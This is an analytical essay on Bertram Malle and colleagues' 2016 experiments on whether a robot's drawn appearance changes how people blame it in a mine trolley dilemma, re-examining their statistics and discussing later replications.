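# Robot appearance and moral blame: Bertram Malle and colleagues' 2016 study "Which Robot Am I Thinking About?"

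## The 2015 finding and the question it left open

Researchers who study moral judgments of robots examine how ordinary people evaluate a machine's decision when human lives depend on it. Most of their experiments use short written stories. Some participants read that a human made the decision, others read that a robot did, and the researchers compare their answers. In 2015 a group around the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz used this method and found a human–robot asymmetry. In a dilemma where every option leads to deaths, people blamed a human more for acting than for not acting, but their blame for a robot did not follow this pattern. A year later, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz worked with Jodi Forlizzi and John Voiklis and added drawings to the story. The asymmetry appeared for a mechanical-looking robot in two of three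 experiments and largely vanished for a human-looking one.

Malle is a professor at Brown University who studies how people judge one another's behaviour, particularly how they assign blame, and how they interact with robots. From 2014 to 2019, he and Scheutz, at Tufts University, ran a project on moral competence in robots with funding from the US Office of Naval Research.

Their reason for asking what people expect of such robots is mostly practical. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers had argued for years about whether anyone should build machines that can harm people, but hardly anyone had asked the public, whose views will help decide which robots end up in hospitals, mines and homes. Malle and Scheutz argued in 2015 that researchers who wait to see how society comes to regard robots will miss the chance to design them well. They wanted to know which capacities people expect of one another,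 since people will probably expect at least some of the same capacities from a robot that works beside them. They did not claim that public opinion settles what a robot ought to do.

### The mine dilemma

The group could not stage a fatal accident in a laboratory, so they used a story. They adapted the trolley dilemma, long used by philosophers and psychologists, in which a runaway train is about to kill five people and someone can switch it onto another track where it will kill only one. Scheutz and Malle explain in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that they moved the story into a coal mine because they thought readers would find it easier to imagine, and because it let them replace the human with a robot without changing anything else. A robot servicing equipment in a mine is less strange to read about than one walking past a tram line.

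In the story, a repairman or a repair robot is checking the rail system for the trains that carry miners through a mine. At a switch that can send a train onto either of two rails, the agent notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering, and has to decide whether to divert it onto the side rail. If the train keeps going, it will crash into a massive wall and all four will die. If it goes onto the side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill a single miner who is working there, wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool.

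Action here means sending the train onto the side rail, which kills one person and saves four. Inaction means leaving the switch alone and letting the four die. The agent wrongs somebody either way, because a duty to rescue people in danger conflicts with a prohibition on killing.

### Permissibility, wrongness and blame

Psychologists have measured "moral judgment" with many different questions. Malle thinks these questions are not interchangeable, though psychologists have often treated them as if they were. In the 2015 study, participants answered three of them.

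Permissibility judgments concern whether a rule allows an action, such as switching the train. People usually make them before anything has happened, and they tend to answer yes or no. Wrongness judgments concern whether something the agent has done on purpose broke a moral norm, and they take the agent's reasons into account. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter because he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot, which is not wrong although hurting one's daughter normally is. Blame judgments concern the agent and come in degrees. One can ask how much blame a person deserves for what happened, but it is odd to ask how wrong "what happened" was. Malle searched a billion-word corpus of American English for that phrase and found no instance of it.

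Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, had already treated blame as a unique kind of moral judgment. On this account, an observer who sees a norm violation asks first whether the agent caused it, then whether the agent did it intentionally. If so, the observer considers whether the agent's reasons justify the act, and a good justification lowers the blame while a bad one raises it. If not, the observer considers preventability, meaning whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and had an obligation to. For example, if two drivers each hit a child without meaning any harm, the one who was looking at a phone gets a lot of blame and the one who could not have seen the child gets little.

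The evidence for such a clean separation is mixed, and Malle's own review includes findings that count against it. O'Hara and colleagues found in 2010 that people gave very similar ratings whether the question used "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no average differences among a similar set of terms in 2017. Malle replies that such studies asked about acts already performed and used rating scales for every question, which may have led people to treat the questions as the same. This is reasonable, but he offers it as a conjecture and says that a proper comparison has yet to be done.

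Dilemmas give a further reason to ask about blame separately. Scheutz and Malle cite the philosopher Byron Williston, who argued that a person in a true dilemma may do something wrong and still not deserve blame, because every option involved some wrong. The distinction matters even more for a robot. The rule about trains and miners can be the same for a robot as for a human, but blame, if Malle is right about how it works, depends on what the observer believes about the agent: whether it chose, what its reasons were, and what else it could have done. Readers have to supply those beliefs themselves, and they have much less to base them on when the agent is a robot.

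### The two experiments

The 2015 study consisted of two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. In the first, participants judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, and about 71 percent said it was, according to Scheutz and Malle. Malle's 2021 review gives 65 percent, most likely for the human agent alone, since he reports it alongside wrongness figures for that agent. If so, and if the two groups were of similar size, the share for the robot was in the high seventies. This fits the researchers' conclusion that people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

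In the second experiment participants learned what the agent had decided. For some the agent switched the train, and for others it did not. They then said whether the decision was morally wrong, yes or no, and how much blame the agent deserved. Scheutz and Malle restate the results, with blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Called action wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Called inaction wrong | 15% | 30% |
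| Mean blame for action | 60 | 40 |
| Mean blame for inaction | 12 | 29 |
| Blame difference (action minus inaction) | 48 | 11 |

Although 65 percent of people thought a human repairman may switch the train, nearly half called it wrong once he had done so, more than the 35 percent or so one would expect. Malle takes this as a sign that "not permissible" and "wrong" are different judgments. As further evidence, he notes that people defended their permissibility answers mostly by the good or bad consequences, and their wrongness answers more by norms and the agent's mental state.

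The 2016 paper set out to extend the finding that people judged the human and the robot differently. More people considered it wrong for the human to act than to hold back, while more people considered it wrong for the robot to hold back than to act, a statistically significant contrast (z = 3.4, p < .001). Both received more blame for action than for inaction, but the gap was 11 points for the robot and 48 for the human.

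Later descriptions overstate the 2015 finding on blame. Malle and Scheutz introduce the asymmetry in 2016 as a full reversal, in which people blame robots more for inaction than for action. In the 2015 means, people blamed the robot less than the human for acting (40 against 60) and more than the human for doing nothing (29 against 12), but they blamed both agents more for acting than for doing nothing. The 2015 data therefore support only the weaker claim that this difference between action and inaction is much smaller when the agent is a robot. The yes-or-no wrongness question produced the reversal and the blame slider did not, which is a slight problem for Malle's theory because blame is supposed to be the judgment most sensitive to who the agent is.

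The result came from fairly small samples. If the 316 participants were split about evenly between the two experiments, around forty people read each combination of agent and decision in the second. The difference between 30 and 13 percent for the robot would then amount to about seven people. The difference for the human, 49 against 15 percent, is larger and so more reliable.

Early evidence also suggested that the asymmetry depends on how the story is told. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a book chapter that Scheutz and Malle drafted while the 2015 paper was under review but that appeared in 2021, reports a study in which 199 people read a modified version. In the original, the single miner's death was meant to be a side effect of saving the four by sending the train onto a side rail, where he happened to be. In the new version, his death was the means of rescue, because hitting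 him slowed the train. The new text also described the decision as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" and stressed that the four could be saved. The difference between human and robot disappeared. For both agents, people blamed action more than inaction (41.6 against 21.5 on average), and more of them called action wrong (36 percent) than inaction (16 percent).

Scheutz and Malle suspect that the original story may be partly at fault because it allowed two readings. People may have thought the human was using the miner as a means, while the robot was facing an unfortunate side effect. If so, the 2015 asymmetry would come from two interpretations of the event, and no special standard for robots would be needed to explain it. They also concede that the references to saving lives could have changed the answers by themselves, so the new experiment cannot show which change was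 responsible for the difference. By 2016 the group had also found in other studies that drawing attention to the victims could remove the asymmetry, and they included two wordings of the decision in the next experiment to test this.

The same chapter reports an order effect among participants, who each judged a robot and a human in the same situation. Of those who judged the robot first, 33 percent called its action wrong, compared with 24 percent of those who judged it after the human. Human inaction showed the opposite pattern, with 14 percent calling it wrong when they judged the human first and 35 percent when they judged the human after the robot. Scheutz and Malle speculate that a passive robot merely meets expectations for a machine, and that a human who then does the same looks worse by comparison. The order effect suggests that people had no fixed idea of what the robot was and formed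 one from whatever cues were available.

### Which robot?

The story in the 2015 study called the robot "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" and described none of its physical features. Malle's group chose those words to suggest a machine that could exist in the near future, and they kept the events identical for human and robot so that readers would credit both with similar abilities. Participants' explanations suggest that this partly worked. Most judged the two agents by the same considerations, such as how many people lived or died, whether the act was allowed, and whether the agent could choose, but about 30 percent rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent.

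People who read the same wording may picture different robots. Malle and Scheutz ask whether readers had in mind something like the friendly R2-D2 of *Star Wars* or the murderous computer HAL of *2001*, or something too vague to support any conclusion. One participant may have imagined a metal arm on wheels and another an android in a hard hat, and the averages would not show the difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the readers pictured a humanlike robot and blamed it exactly as they would a man, 60 for action and 12 for inaction, while the other half pictured a machine and gave it 20 and 46. The means would be 40 and 29, as they were in 2015, and would not show that the two halves had opposite patterns of blame.

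Earlier work had found that people's responses to a robot depend on its facial features, gaze, height and voice, and on how close it stands. But there was no theory of when appearance matters or for which responses, and nobody had tested whether it changes moral judgments. Comparing real robots would not have helped much, because any two differ in many ways at once.

In their 2016 study, Malle and colleagues therefore kept the mine scenario but showed people a picture of the agent. They tested whether the asymmetry would persist when people could see the robot. If it had come from unrealistic mental images of robots, a picture might weaken it by making those images more realistic. They also tested whether the asymmetry depended on the robot's appearance, using the same description for a mechanical robot and a humanoid one.

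## Three experiments with drawings of the agent

### Four agents and one story

Malle and Scheutz had Justin Finkenaur draw the agent at the switch as an AI console, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a human repairman. They meant the four drawings to form a scale from machine to human, in that order.

Both robots kept the description from 2015, while the AI and the human had their own labels. The claim about appearance depends on comparing the two robots, because only the drawing or chance can explain a difference in how people judge them. A difference in how people judge the human and the mechanical robot could also come from the word "robot".

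Some participants saw a single picture of the agent with the story. Others saw five pictures in sequence, starting with that same one, each beside a new paragraph. All of them came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read only one version of the story, so nobody could compare a robot with a human. They answered the same questions about wrongness and blame as participants in 2015 and explained both answers. They also rated how trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and well liked the agent was.

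### Experiment 1

The first experiment had 633 participants. Malle and Scheutz crossed the four agents with two decisions (action or inaction), two picture formats and two wordings. In the neutral wording, the agent decides whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and in the victim wording, whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". This made 32 versions of the story, with about 20 readers each.

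Under neutral phrasing, people gave the human a mean blame rating of 47.9 for action and 27.8 for inaction, a blame difference of +20.1. They gave the mechanical robot 24.0 for action and 31.4 for inaction, a difference of −7.4. The 27.5-point gap between these two differences is statistically significant (F(1, 310) = 6.08, p = .014). People also blamed the humanoid robot and the AI more for action than for inaction, with a difference of +10.3 for the humanoid robot, and neither agent's blame difference was significantly different from the human's.

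The 2016 blame means show a full reversal, unlike the 2015 means, but this reversal is much less certain than the gap between the agents. Based on the published F value, the standard error of one agent's blame difference (roughly, how far a result from a sample this size tends to fall from the true value) is about 8 points. The mechanical robot's difference of −7.4 is less than one standard error from zero, so people may have blamed the robot equally for both decisions, or even slightly more for acting.

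### Do the two robots differ?

The blame differences for the mechanical and humanoid robots are 17.7 points apart. Malle and Scheutz call this comparison "particularly intriguing" because the two descriptions were identical, but the gap is not statistically significant (F(1, 310) = 2.54, p = .11). They base their conclusion that appearance matters on two other tests, which show that the mechanical robot differs significantly from the human and the humanoid robot does not.

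Those two results do not show that the robots differ from each other. A non-significant test means that the data are compatible with no difference, not that there is none. The humanoid robot is 9.8 points from the human and 17.7 points from the mechanical robot, each with a standard error of about 11. A gap would have to be about twice its standard error, or 22 points, to be significant, and neither is. If this made the humanoid robot "the same as" the human, it would also make it "the same as" the mechanical robot, yet the human and the mechanical robot are supposed to differ. The averages put the humanoid robot somewhat closer to the human, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which of the two it should be grouped with.

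A larger sample could have produced a significant result. Only about 160 people read about one of the two robots under neutral phrasing, around 40 for each combination of robot and decision. If the true gap is exactly the 17.7 points observed, an experiment of that size would find a significant result only about 36 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent (called 80 percent power), which requires an expected gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Here it was 1.59 (the square root of 2.54). Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the sample would have to be (2.8 / 1.59)², or about 3.1, times as large, which is roughly 490 people in those four groups. If the true gap is smaller than 17.7 points, even 490 would be too few.

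The paper draws its conclusion "tentatively". Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance*, are less cautious and describe the result as a "reversal" of people's moral judgments that depends on whether they see a mechanical or a humanoid robot. The averages do point in opposite directions, but a p-value of .11 is weak evidence of a reversal.

Ratings of the two robots' other qualities did not differ either. People rated the human more favourably than any of the machines, and they rated agents that acted more favourably than agents that did not. They considered even the human more intelligent and trustworthy when he acted, although they also blamed him more for it.

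### Wrongness, and people who would not blame a machine

None of the three experiments reproduced the 2015 reversal in answers to the wrongness question. The difference between the human and the mechanical robot was not significant in the first (p = .35) or the third (p = .31). The second showed a trend (p = .06) in only one picture format, and it disappeared when the researchers analysed all four agents. Malle and Scheutz write that their other recent studies had usually found a weak effect or none. They suggest that people hesitate to call either decision wrong, partly because the dilemma provides reasons for both. This is plausible, but the 2015 participants faced nearly the same dilemma, and 49 percent of them called the human's action wrong, compared with 25 percent in Experiment 3.

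Experiment 1 did produce one result that nobody had predicted. Participants who saw a single picture were less likely to say that the mechanical robot had acted wrongly (14 percent) than that the human had (27 percent). With five pictures the order switched, to 27 percent for the robot and 20 percent for the human (p = .02). An experiment with so many possible comparisons will produce a few such results by chance.

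Many participants refused to treat a machine as something one can blame, explaining that it was only a machine or that its programmers were responsible. Among those who judged an artificial agent, 35.5 percent did this in Experiment 1, 32.5 percent in Experiment 2 and 23 percent in Experiment 3. Fewer people, between 12 and 17 percent, rejected the question about wrongness, which fits Malle's distinction between judgments of blame and wrongness.

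These refusals distort the averages, since people who refused often set the slider to zero. In the single-picture half of Experiment 1, for example, the mechanical robot seemed to get less blame overall than the human (27.8 against 38.7, p = .054), but this pattern disappeared when the researchers excluded the 56 people who had refused. They therefore analysed each experiment with and without the refusers, and the main results hardly changed.

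The second analysis excludes people who refused to blame a robot. Only readers of the robot stories can refuse in this way, so the exclusions shrink only one side of the comparison. In Experiment 2, people also refused more often when the agent had done nothing than when it had acted. The remaining groups are therefore no longer randomly assigned, and the results for the full sample deserve more weight.

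### The wording of the decision

All the blame results from Experiment 1 described so far come from the half of the sample that read the neutral phrasing. With the victim phrasing, the asymmetry between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared (F = 0), as it had in the modified story that Scheutz and Malle tested.

A significant asymmetry under one wording and a null result under the other do not show that mentioning the victim removes the asymmetry, and the same caution applies to comparing the two robots. A direct test of the difference between the wordings, calculated from the two published F values, gives a p of about .08. On this experiment alone, it is reasonable to suspect that phrasing has an effect.

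The 2015 study complicates this, because its first experiment had already used the victim wording. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed that experiment's answers, which were all about permissibility, and found that 73.5 percent of participants allowed the sacrifice for the robot and 65.4 percent for the human. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .36), so there was no reliable asymmetry for the wording to remove.

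The second 2015 experiment, which produced the blame figures, is harder to account for. When Scheutz and Malle adapted its story, they identified one paragraph as written specially for the new version, and the sentence about directing the train toward the single miner does not seem to be part of it. They may have kept that sentence unchanged from 2015. If so, people in 2015 showed the asymmetry with the same wording that seemed to eliminate it a year later.

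### Experiment 2: a failure to replicate

Malle and Scheutz then repeated the experiment with 941 new participants, about 30 for each version. They kept the agents, decisions and wordings but replaced the single picture with a set of four that did not include the opening picture of the agent.

The asymmetry did not come back, even under neutral phrasing. People blamed all four agents considerably more for action than for inaction. The difference was 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot, so the gap between them had shrunk from 27.5 points to 4.7. The gap was still in the expected direction and grew when the researchers left out the 81 people who refused to blame the robot, but it remained non-significant (p = .14). Malle and Scheutz call the mechanical robot's result inexplicable and the experiment a failure to replicate. They report it in full, which makes the paper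 much more useful.

Experiment 1 probably overestimated the effect, which is common when a small study gets a significant result. Bad luck is also possible but less likely. If the true gap were 27.5 points and people's ratings varied as much as in Experiment 1, the neutral half of Experiment 2 would have detected the gap about 85 percent of the time.

### Experiment 3: a chute in place of a switch

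For the third experiment, 423 people read a new version of the dilemma, always with neutral phrasing. The agent could open a chute so that a heavy cart would fall onto the tracks and slow the train, which would save the four miners and kill one. Some participants read only the text, which was about an AI, a robot or a human. Others also saw a single picture of the agent, with the robot shown as either mechanical or humanoid.

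The text-only groups were meant to repeat the 2015 finding. People rated the human's blame at 53.0 for action and 22.3 for inaction, and the robot's at 26.4 for both. Malle and Scheutz report F(1, 175) = 3.55, p = .031. That p-value matches the F value only if the test was one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-sided p-value is .06.

Among participants who saw a picture, the human received average blame ratings of 49.9 for action and 32.2 for inaction, while the mechanical robot received 33.6 and 38.7. The paper reports F(1, 234) = 3.05, p = .08, this time using a two-sided test. A one-sided test is defensible because the direction was predicted from the 2015 study, but the same rule should apply to both comparisons. Both are significant with one-sided tests, and neither is with two-sided tests. The humanoid robot and the AI again did not differ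 significantly from the human.

| Blame difference | Experiment 1, neutral phrasing | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +20.1 | +18.1 | +17.7 |
| Mechanical robot | −7.4 | +13.4 | −5.1 |
| Humanoid robot | +10.3 | in a graph only | in a graph only |
| Gap, human minus mechanical | 27.5 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Two-sided p for the gap | .014 | not significant | .08 |

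Participants in Experiment 3 also answered questions about robots in general. They thought robots had almost no capacity for fear, pain or pleasure and a moderate capacity for self-control, thought and memory. Their answers did not depend on which agent they had read about or seen.

### How much the three experiments show together

Malle and Scheutz respond to the failed replication by saying that the asymmetry is a fairly small effect, so studies will sometimes fail to detect it. They add that a graph of all three experiments gives "some confidence in the general pattern of results".

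This is a fair reply for the human and the mechanical robot. The average of the three gaps in the table, weighted by precision and assuming ratings varied equally in all three, is roughly 12 to 16 points, about two and a half standard errors from zero. Including the victim-phrased half of Experiment 1 lowers the average to between 10 and 12 points, still slightly more than two standard errors from zero.

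Later research also supports a small asymmetry. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect size of d = 0.25 over a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants. In his 2019 lecture *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, Malle gives 0.32 for several studies of the mine dilemma with neutral wording. Both effects are small by the usual conventions. If 0.25 is about right, each of the 2016 experiments had between a 28 and a 49 percent chance of detecting the asymmetry between human and mechanical robot under neutral phrasing. It is therefore unsurprising that one of the three failed to detect it, and detecting it in two would be mildly lucky.

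Komatsu and colleagues ran the chute story again without pictures, in Japan and the United States, and analysed the answers of 1,134 people who had not refused to judge the robot. These people blamed the human 41.2 for action and 14.3 for inaction, and the robot 42.4 and 23.7. The gap between action and inaction was 26.9 for the human and 18.7 for the robot, a difference of about 8 points, compared with 31 points in the much smaller text-only groups of 2016. The asymmetry was significant, but the robot's pattern did not reverse, as people blamed both agents more for acting. The robot differed from the human in getting more blame for doing nothing, though this extra blame was not significant among the Americans alone.

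These later studies compared a human with a robot that people read about, so they provide evidence about the asymmetry but not about whether a drawing of a humanoid robot can remove it. The evidence on that question is still the 17.7 points from Experiment 1 and two experiments in which the humanoid robot did not differ significantly from the human. In one of those two, the mechanical robot did not differ significantly from the human either.

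Malle and colleagues recruited all their participants from Mechanical Turk. They warn that such samples represent the public better than students do but vary more in education and experience, which makes the ratings noisier and small effects harder to find. Age, gender and views about robots made no difference to blame. The only reliable factor was whether a person accepted a robot as a target of blame. Malle and Scheutz say that those who accept it show the asymmetry "quite reliably", although in Experiment 2 even that group did not show it significantly.

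After the 2021 participants had judged the robot in the chute story, Komatsu and colleagues showed them pictures of six robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. About 90 percent of the Americans and all of the Japanese picked one, but their choice was unrelated to how much they had blamed the robot. People may not remember well what they imagined, and an imagined robot may influence them less than a pictured one. Still, if a robot's appearance affects blame, one would expect people who had imagined a more humanlike robot to blame it differently from those who had imagined a machine.

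## Why a drawing might change blame

Malle and Scheutz suggest that a picture of a mechanical robot brings to mind an agent that is more rational than a person, more "utilitarian" (it counts the lives saved) and less troubled by guilt or reputation. This would explain why people blame it less for killing one miner to save four. In their view, a humanoid picture instead leads people to apply the ideas they use for humans, so they blame the robot much as they would blame a man. They add that it would take detailed cultural studies to find out where such mental models come from and how one drawing can trigger them.

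For this explanation to hold, the drawing has to change what people think the robot is like, that impression has to change how they expect it to behave, and that expectation has to change how much they blame it. The 2016 experiments measured blame but very little about people's impressions of the robot or their expectations of it.

The last step also assumes that people will accept cold calculation from a machine that they would not accept from a person. People would probably blame a repairman more if he killed someone and felt no guilt.

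### What people picture when they read "robot"

In the 2016 paper, Malle and Scheutz conclude that people who read about a robot without seeing a picture think of a mechanical one. They base this on the asymmetry, which was first found with a robot that people only read about and then appeared with the mechanical drawing but not with the humanoid one. If they are right, people should blame a robot without a picture in the same pattern as the mechanical one. In Experiment 3, people who only read about the robot blamed it equally for action and inaction, which is closer to the result for the mechanical drawing than to the result for the human.

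The data are too noisy to tell whether the text-only robot's blame difference was closer to the mechanical robot's or the humanoid robot's. Its standard error, calculated from the published F value, is about 12 points, so the true difference could easily be between −23 and +23. That range includes both the mechanical robot's −5.1 in the same experiment and the humanoid robot's +10.3 in Experiment 1. The 2015 robot, which people also read about without a picture, had a blame difference of +11, almost the same as the humanoid robot's a year later.

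When Komatsu and colleagues asked people directly which of six robots they had imagined, Japanese participants chose two machine-like ones relatively more often than Americans did. The Japanese participants also showed a larger gap between robot and human in blame for inaction (d = 0.42 against 0.24, where d is the gap in standard deviations), as one would expect if imagining a mechanical robot produces that gap. But the difference between the countries' gaps was well within chance, and the picture a person chose was unrelated to how they assigned blame.

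### Did the drawing change the robot's perceived mind?

Participants in Experiment 3 gave the same ratings of robots' mental capacities whichever agent they had seen. This may not count against the first step of the explanation, because the questions were about robots in general. A participant who had just seen a humanoid robot at a mine switch might think that this robot could deliberate and still answer that robots usually cannot. Answers to the three questions about self-control, thought and memory were also not very consistent with one another (reliability of .63, where 1 is perfect).

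Two other results are harder to dismiss because they concern the robot in the picture. People rated the two robots as equally intelligent and trustworthy. In Experiments 1 and 2, about the same proportion of people refused to blame each robot, although one might expect fewer people to object that a humanoid robot is "only a machine".

Appearance can affect how people think of a robot's mind. In his 2019 lecture, Malle reported that people ascribed more social and moral understanding to robots that looked more human, with a correlation of .52 across 24 real robots. Those robots ranged from lifelike androids to boxes on wheels, so they differed from one another much more than the two drawings did.

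In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) used written descriptions to test whether such a change in perceived mind would also affect moral judgment. They assigned 625 British participants to read about a human or one of four machines, all named Alice. The descriptions of the machines combined high or low agency (planning and acting) with high or low experience (feeling). Participants then read nine short stories, such as one in which Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. They rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was.

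Zhang and colleagues fitted equations that predict wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), all on scales from 0 to 1:

- Human: W = 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI + 0.161
- High-agency machine: W = 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI + 0.198
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.380H + 0.222I + 0.198

People judged a machine more like a human when they thought it could plan and act. For a severe accident that nobody intended (H = 1, I = 0), the predicted wrongness is 0.37 for the human, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.58 for the low-agency machine. Over all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance from the human equation is 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones.

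Experience had no such reliable effect, which fits poorly with the 2016 explanation because guilt is a feeling. But the experiment did not rule out an effect. Zhang and colleagues dropped every term for experience because none was significant in both versions of their analysis, although one was significant in the simpler version. They also suggest that guilt or remorse might matter even if experience as a whole does not. They asked participants about wrongness, using stories mostly about accidents, bias and offence, so the result may not apply to blame in a dilemma.

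### The AI without a body

People blamed the AI, which was only a console, more for action than for inaction, as they did the human. If a more human appearance leads to more human-like blame, they should have judged the AI least like the human. In Experiment 3, 27 percent called the AI's action wrong and 22 percent its inaction, close to the human's 25 and 20 percent. The mechanical robot had the opposite pattern, with 18 percent for action and 24 percent for inaction. None of these wrongness differences is reliable, but the AI's pattern also matched the human's in the blame results.

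Malle and Scheutz say they have no ready explanation, but they guess that people know humanoid robots from films and books and apply their ordinary ideas about blame to them, whereas most people have no mental model of an AI. Without one, people may fall back on what would be right or wrong for anyone, a standard they mostly take from judging humans. In the groups of Experiment 3 that saw pictures, 45 percent refused to blame the AI, compared with 26 percent for the two robots. This fits the idea that people did not know how to judge the AI, though they may instead have been more certain that it was a machine.

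A dilemma that Malle described in 2019 counts against the guess that people judge an AI by human standards for lack of anything better. In the dilemma, a missile strike would stop two suicide bombers but would probably kill a child. People blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it (d = 0.55 and 0.58 in two studies). If the guess were right, they should have judged an AI the same way, but they did not show this difference for either an AI or an autonomous drone.

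Chatbots are now in mass use, so the claim that people have no mental model of an AI is also less plausible than in 2016. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, such as animals and a rock. Participants considered ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They thought most of the AI systems had some ability to plan and act, but less than an ant. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

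People evidently distinguish AI systems from humans and from one another. This does not prove that they have a settled model of AI, since they can give a rating on a slider without one. Ladak and colleagues also did not ask about dilemmas, and a console that controls the switches in a mine is not much like a chatbot. Still, if Malle and Scheutz guessed right, participants in the same experiment today should judge the AI and the human more differently than participants did in 2016.

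### Do people want a robot to make the sacrifice?

According to the 2016 explanation, people find it more acceptable for a mechanical robot to sacrifice one person for the good of many. If so, we would expect more people to say that a robot may, or should, divert the train. The 2015 results were consistent with this prediction, but results from later American samples mostly were not.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine dilemma to 1,002 American adults, with an illustration of a human or a robot at the switch. The share who said that diverting the train was permitted was 71.1 percent for both the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people said that the robot should divert it (78.7 percent) than said the repairman should (73.1 percent), but the difference was not significant (p = .14). Komatsu and colleagues also found no difference among Americans in the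 chute story, though Japanese participants were more willing to allow a robot to make the sacrifice (50.6 percent) than a human (39.7 percent).

When Chen and Xie told another group that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share who would permit the sacrifice fell to 61.8 percent. Mentioning the engineers thus changed people's answers more than replacing the man with a robot did.

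People do not always want a robot to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on a rescue dilemma in which the agent had to act. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent accident victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident.

These results weaken the middle step of the explanation but do not refute it. People may predict that a robot will count lives without thinking that it should, and participants in these studies judged only what it may or should do. Chen and Xie also did not compare a mechanical robot with a humanoid one.

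### Excusing a human who does nothing

By 2019, Malle had proposed that people blame the repairman less for letting the four die because they imagine making his decision themselves. Killing someone feels terribly hard, so they understand why he might not do it. They do not imagine a robot's decision in this way, so they do not make the same allowance for it. On this view, the asymmetry comes from leniency towards humans, and people need not hold robots to a special standard.

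The US–Japan study was partly a test of this idea. Komatsu and colleagues reasoned that moral rules vary between cultures, but people everywhere work out others' reasons in similar ways. Japanese and American participants might therefore disagree about what a robot is allowed to do but should show the same asymmetry in blame.

They first gave a Japanese translation of the switch story to 503 people in Japan. After excluding those who refused to judge the robot, they found that participants blamed the robot and the human almost equally for acting (36.3 for the robot, 38.3 for the human) but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (30.4 against 22.0). They then ran the chute story with 786 Japanese students and 499 Americans. These sample sizes, like the first, include people later excluded for refusing to judge. The extra blame for a robot that did nothing did not differ significantly between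 the countries.

The gap was larger among people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. They gave the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human (d = 0.53), and the gap was similar in both countries. These people had more reason than others to object to inaction, yet they were much more lenient towards the human than towards the robot.

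The similarity between two countries fits Malle's explanation, but it also fits any other explanation that does not depend on culture. For example, people may see a robot that does nothing as a machine that has failed at its job. Komatsu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone imagined the agent's decision.

Malle's lecture describes a more direct test, in which he added a passage to the story where the robot "struggles with the difficult decision" as time runs short. If people blame a robot for inaction because they do not see its choice as hard, the passage should reduce that blame. The gap in blame for inaction between robot and human shrank to d = 0.25, from about 0.60 in the earlier studies.

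This is the best evidence for the explanation, although a gap remained and the comparison is with other studies. By showing the robot struggling, the added passage made the choice look hard and also made the robot seem to have a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports that people held a robot described in mental terms more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. Such language can therefore affect moral judgments of robots in more than one way, and Malle's result could come from sympathy with a hard choice or from a more human mental model of the robot. The 2016 explanation also depends on such a model.

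In 2025 Malle and six colleagues published a much larger set of studies, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, in the journal *Cognition*. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon counts more than 20 studies between this paper and one on euthanasia. The euthanasia paper has eight, so this one, on the trolley dilemma, has at least 13.

Chen and Xie cite the 2025 paper and Malle's earlier work as evidence that people apply similar rules to humans and robots when the single death is a side effect of the rescue, and that they blame humans less because they empathize with humans but not with robots. The type of judgment matters, since people can find an act equally permissible for both agents and still blame them differently. The structure of the dilemma also matters, since the difference in blame disappeared in Scheutz and Malle's earlier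 version, where the miner's death was the means of rescue. But finding that people blame humans less does not show that empathy is the cause.

### Blame for acting and blame for doing nothing

Malle's 2016 explanation is about why people blame a robot less than a human for acting, and the later one is about why they blame it more for doing nothing. The table shows how much more (+) or less (−) blame people gave the robot than the human.

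| Study | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, text only | −20 | +17 |
| 2016, Experiment 1, mechanical robot | −23.9 | +3.6 |
| 2016, Experiment 3, mechanical robot | −16.3 | +6.5 |
| Japan, switch story, refusers excluded | −2.0 | +8.4 |
| US and Japan, chute story, refusers excluded | +1.2 | +9.4 |

In the two 2016 experiments that found the asymmetry, between 71 and 87 percent of the gap is in blame for action, which fits the explanation Malle and Scheutz gave at the time. In the later studies, almost all of the gap is in blame for inaction, as it would be if people were excusing humans for not acting. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a study of robots as moral advisers, reports a similar pattern. There was strong evidence that people blamed a robot more than a human for recommending inaction (d = 0.56), but the evidence was inconclusive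 for recommending action (d = 0.26).

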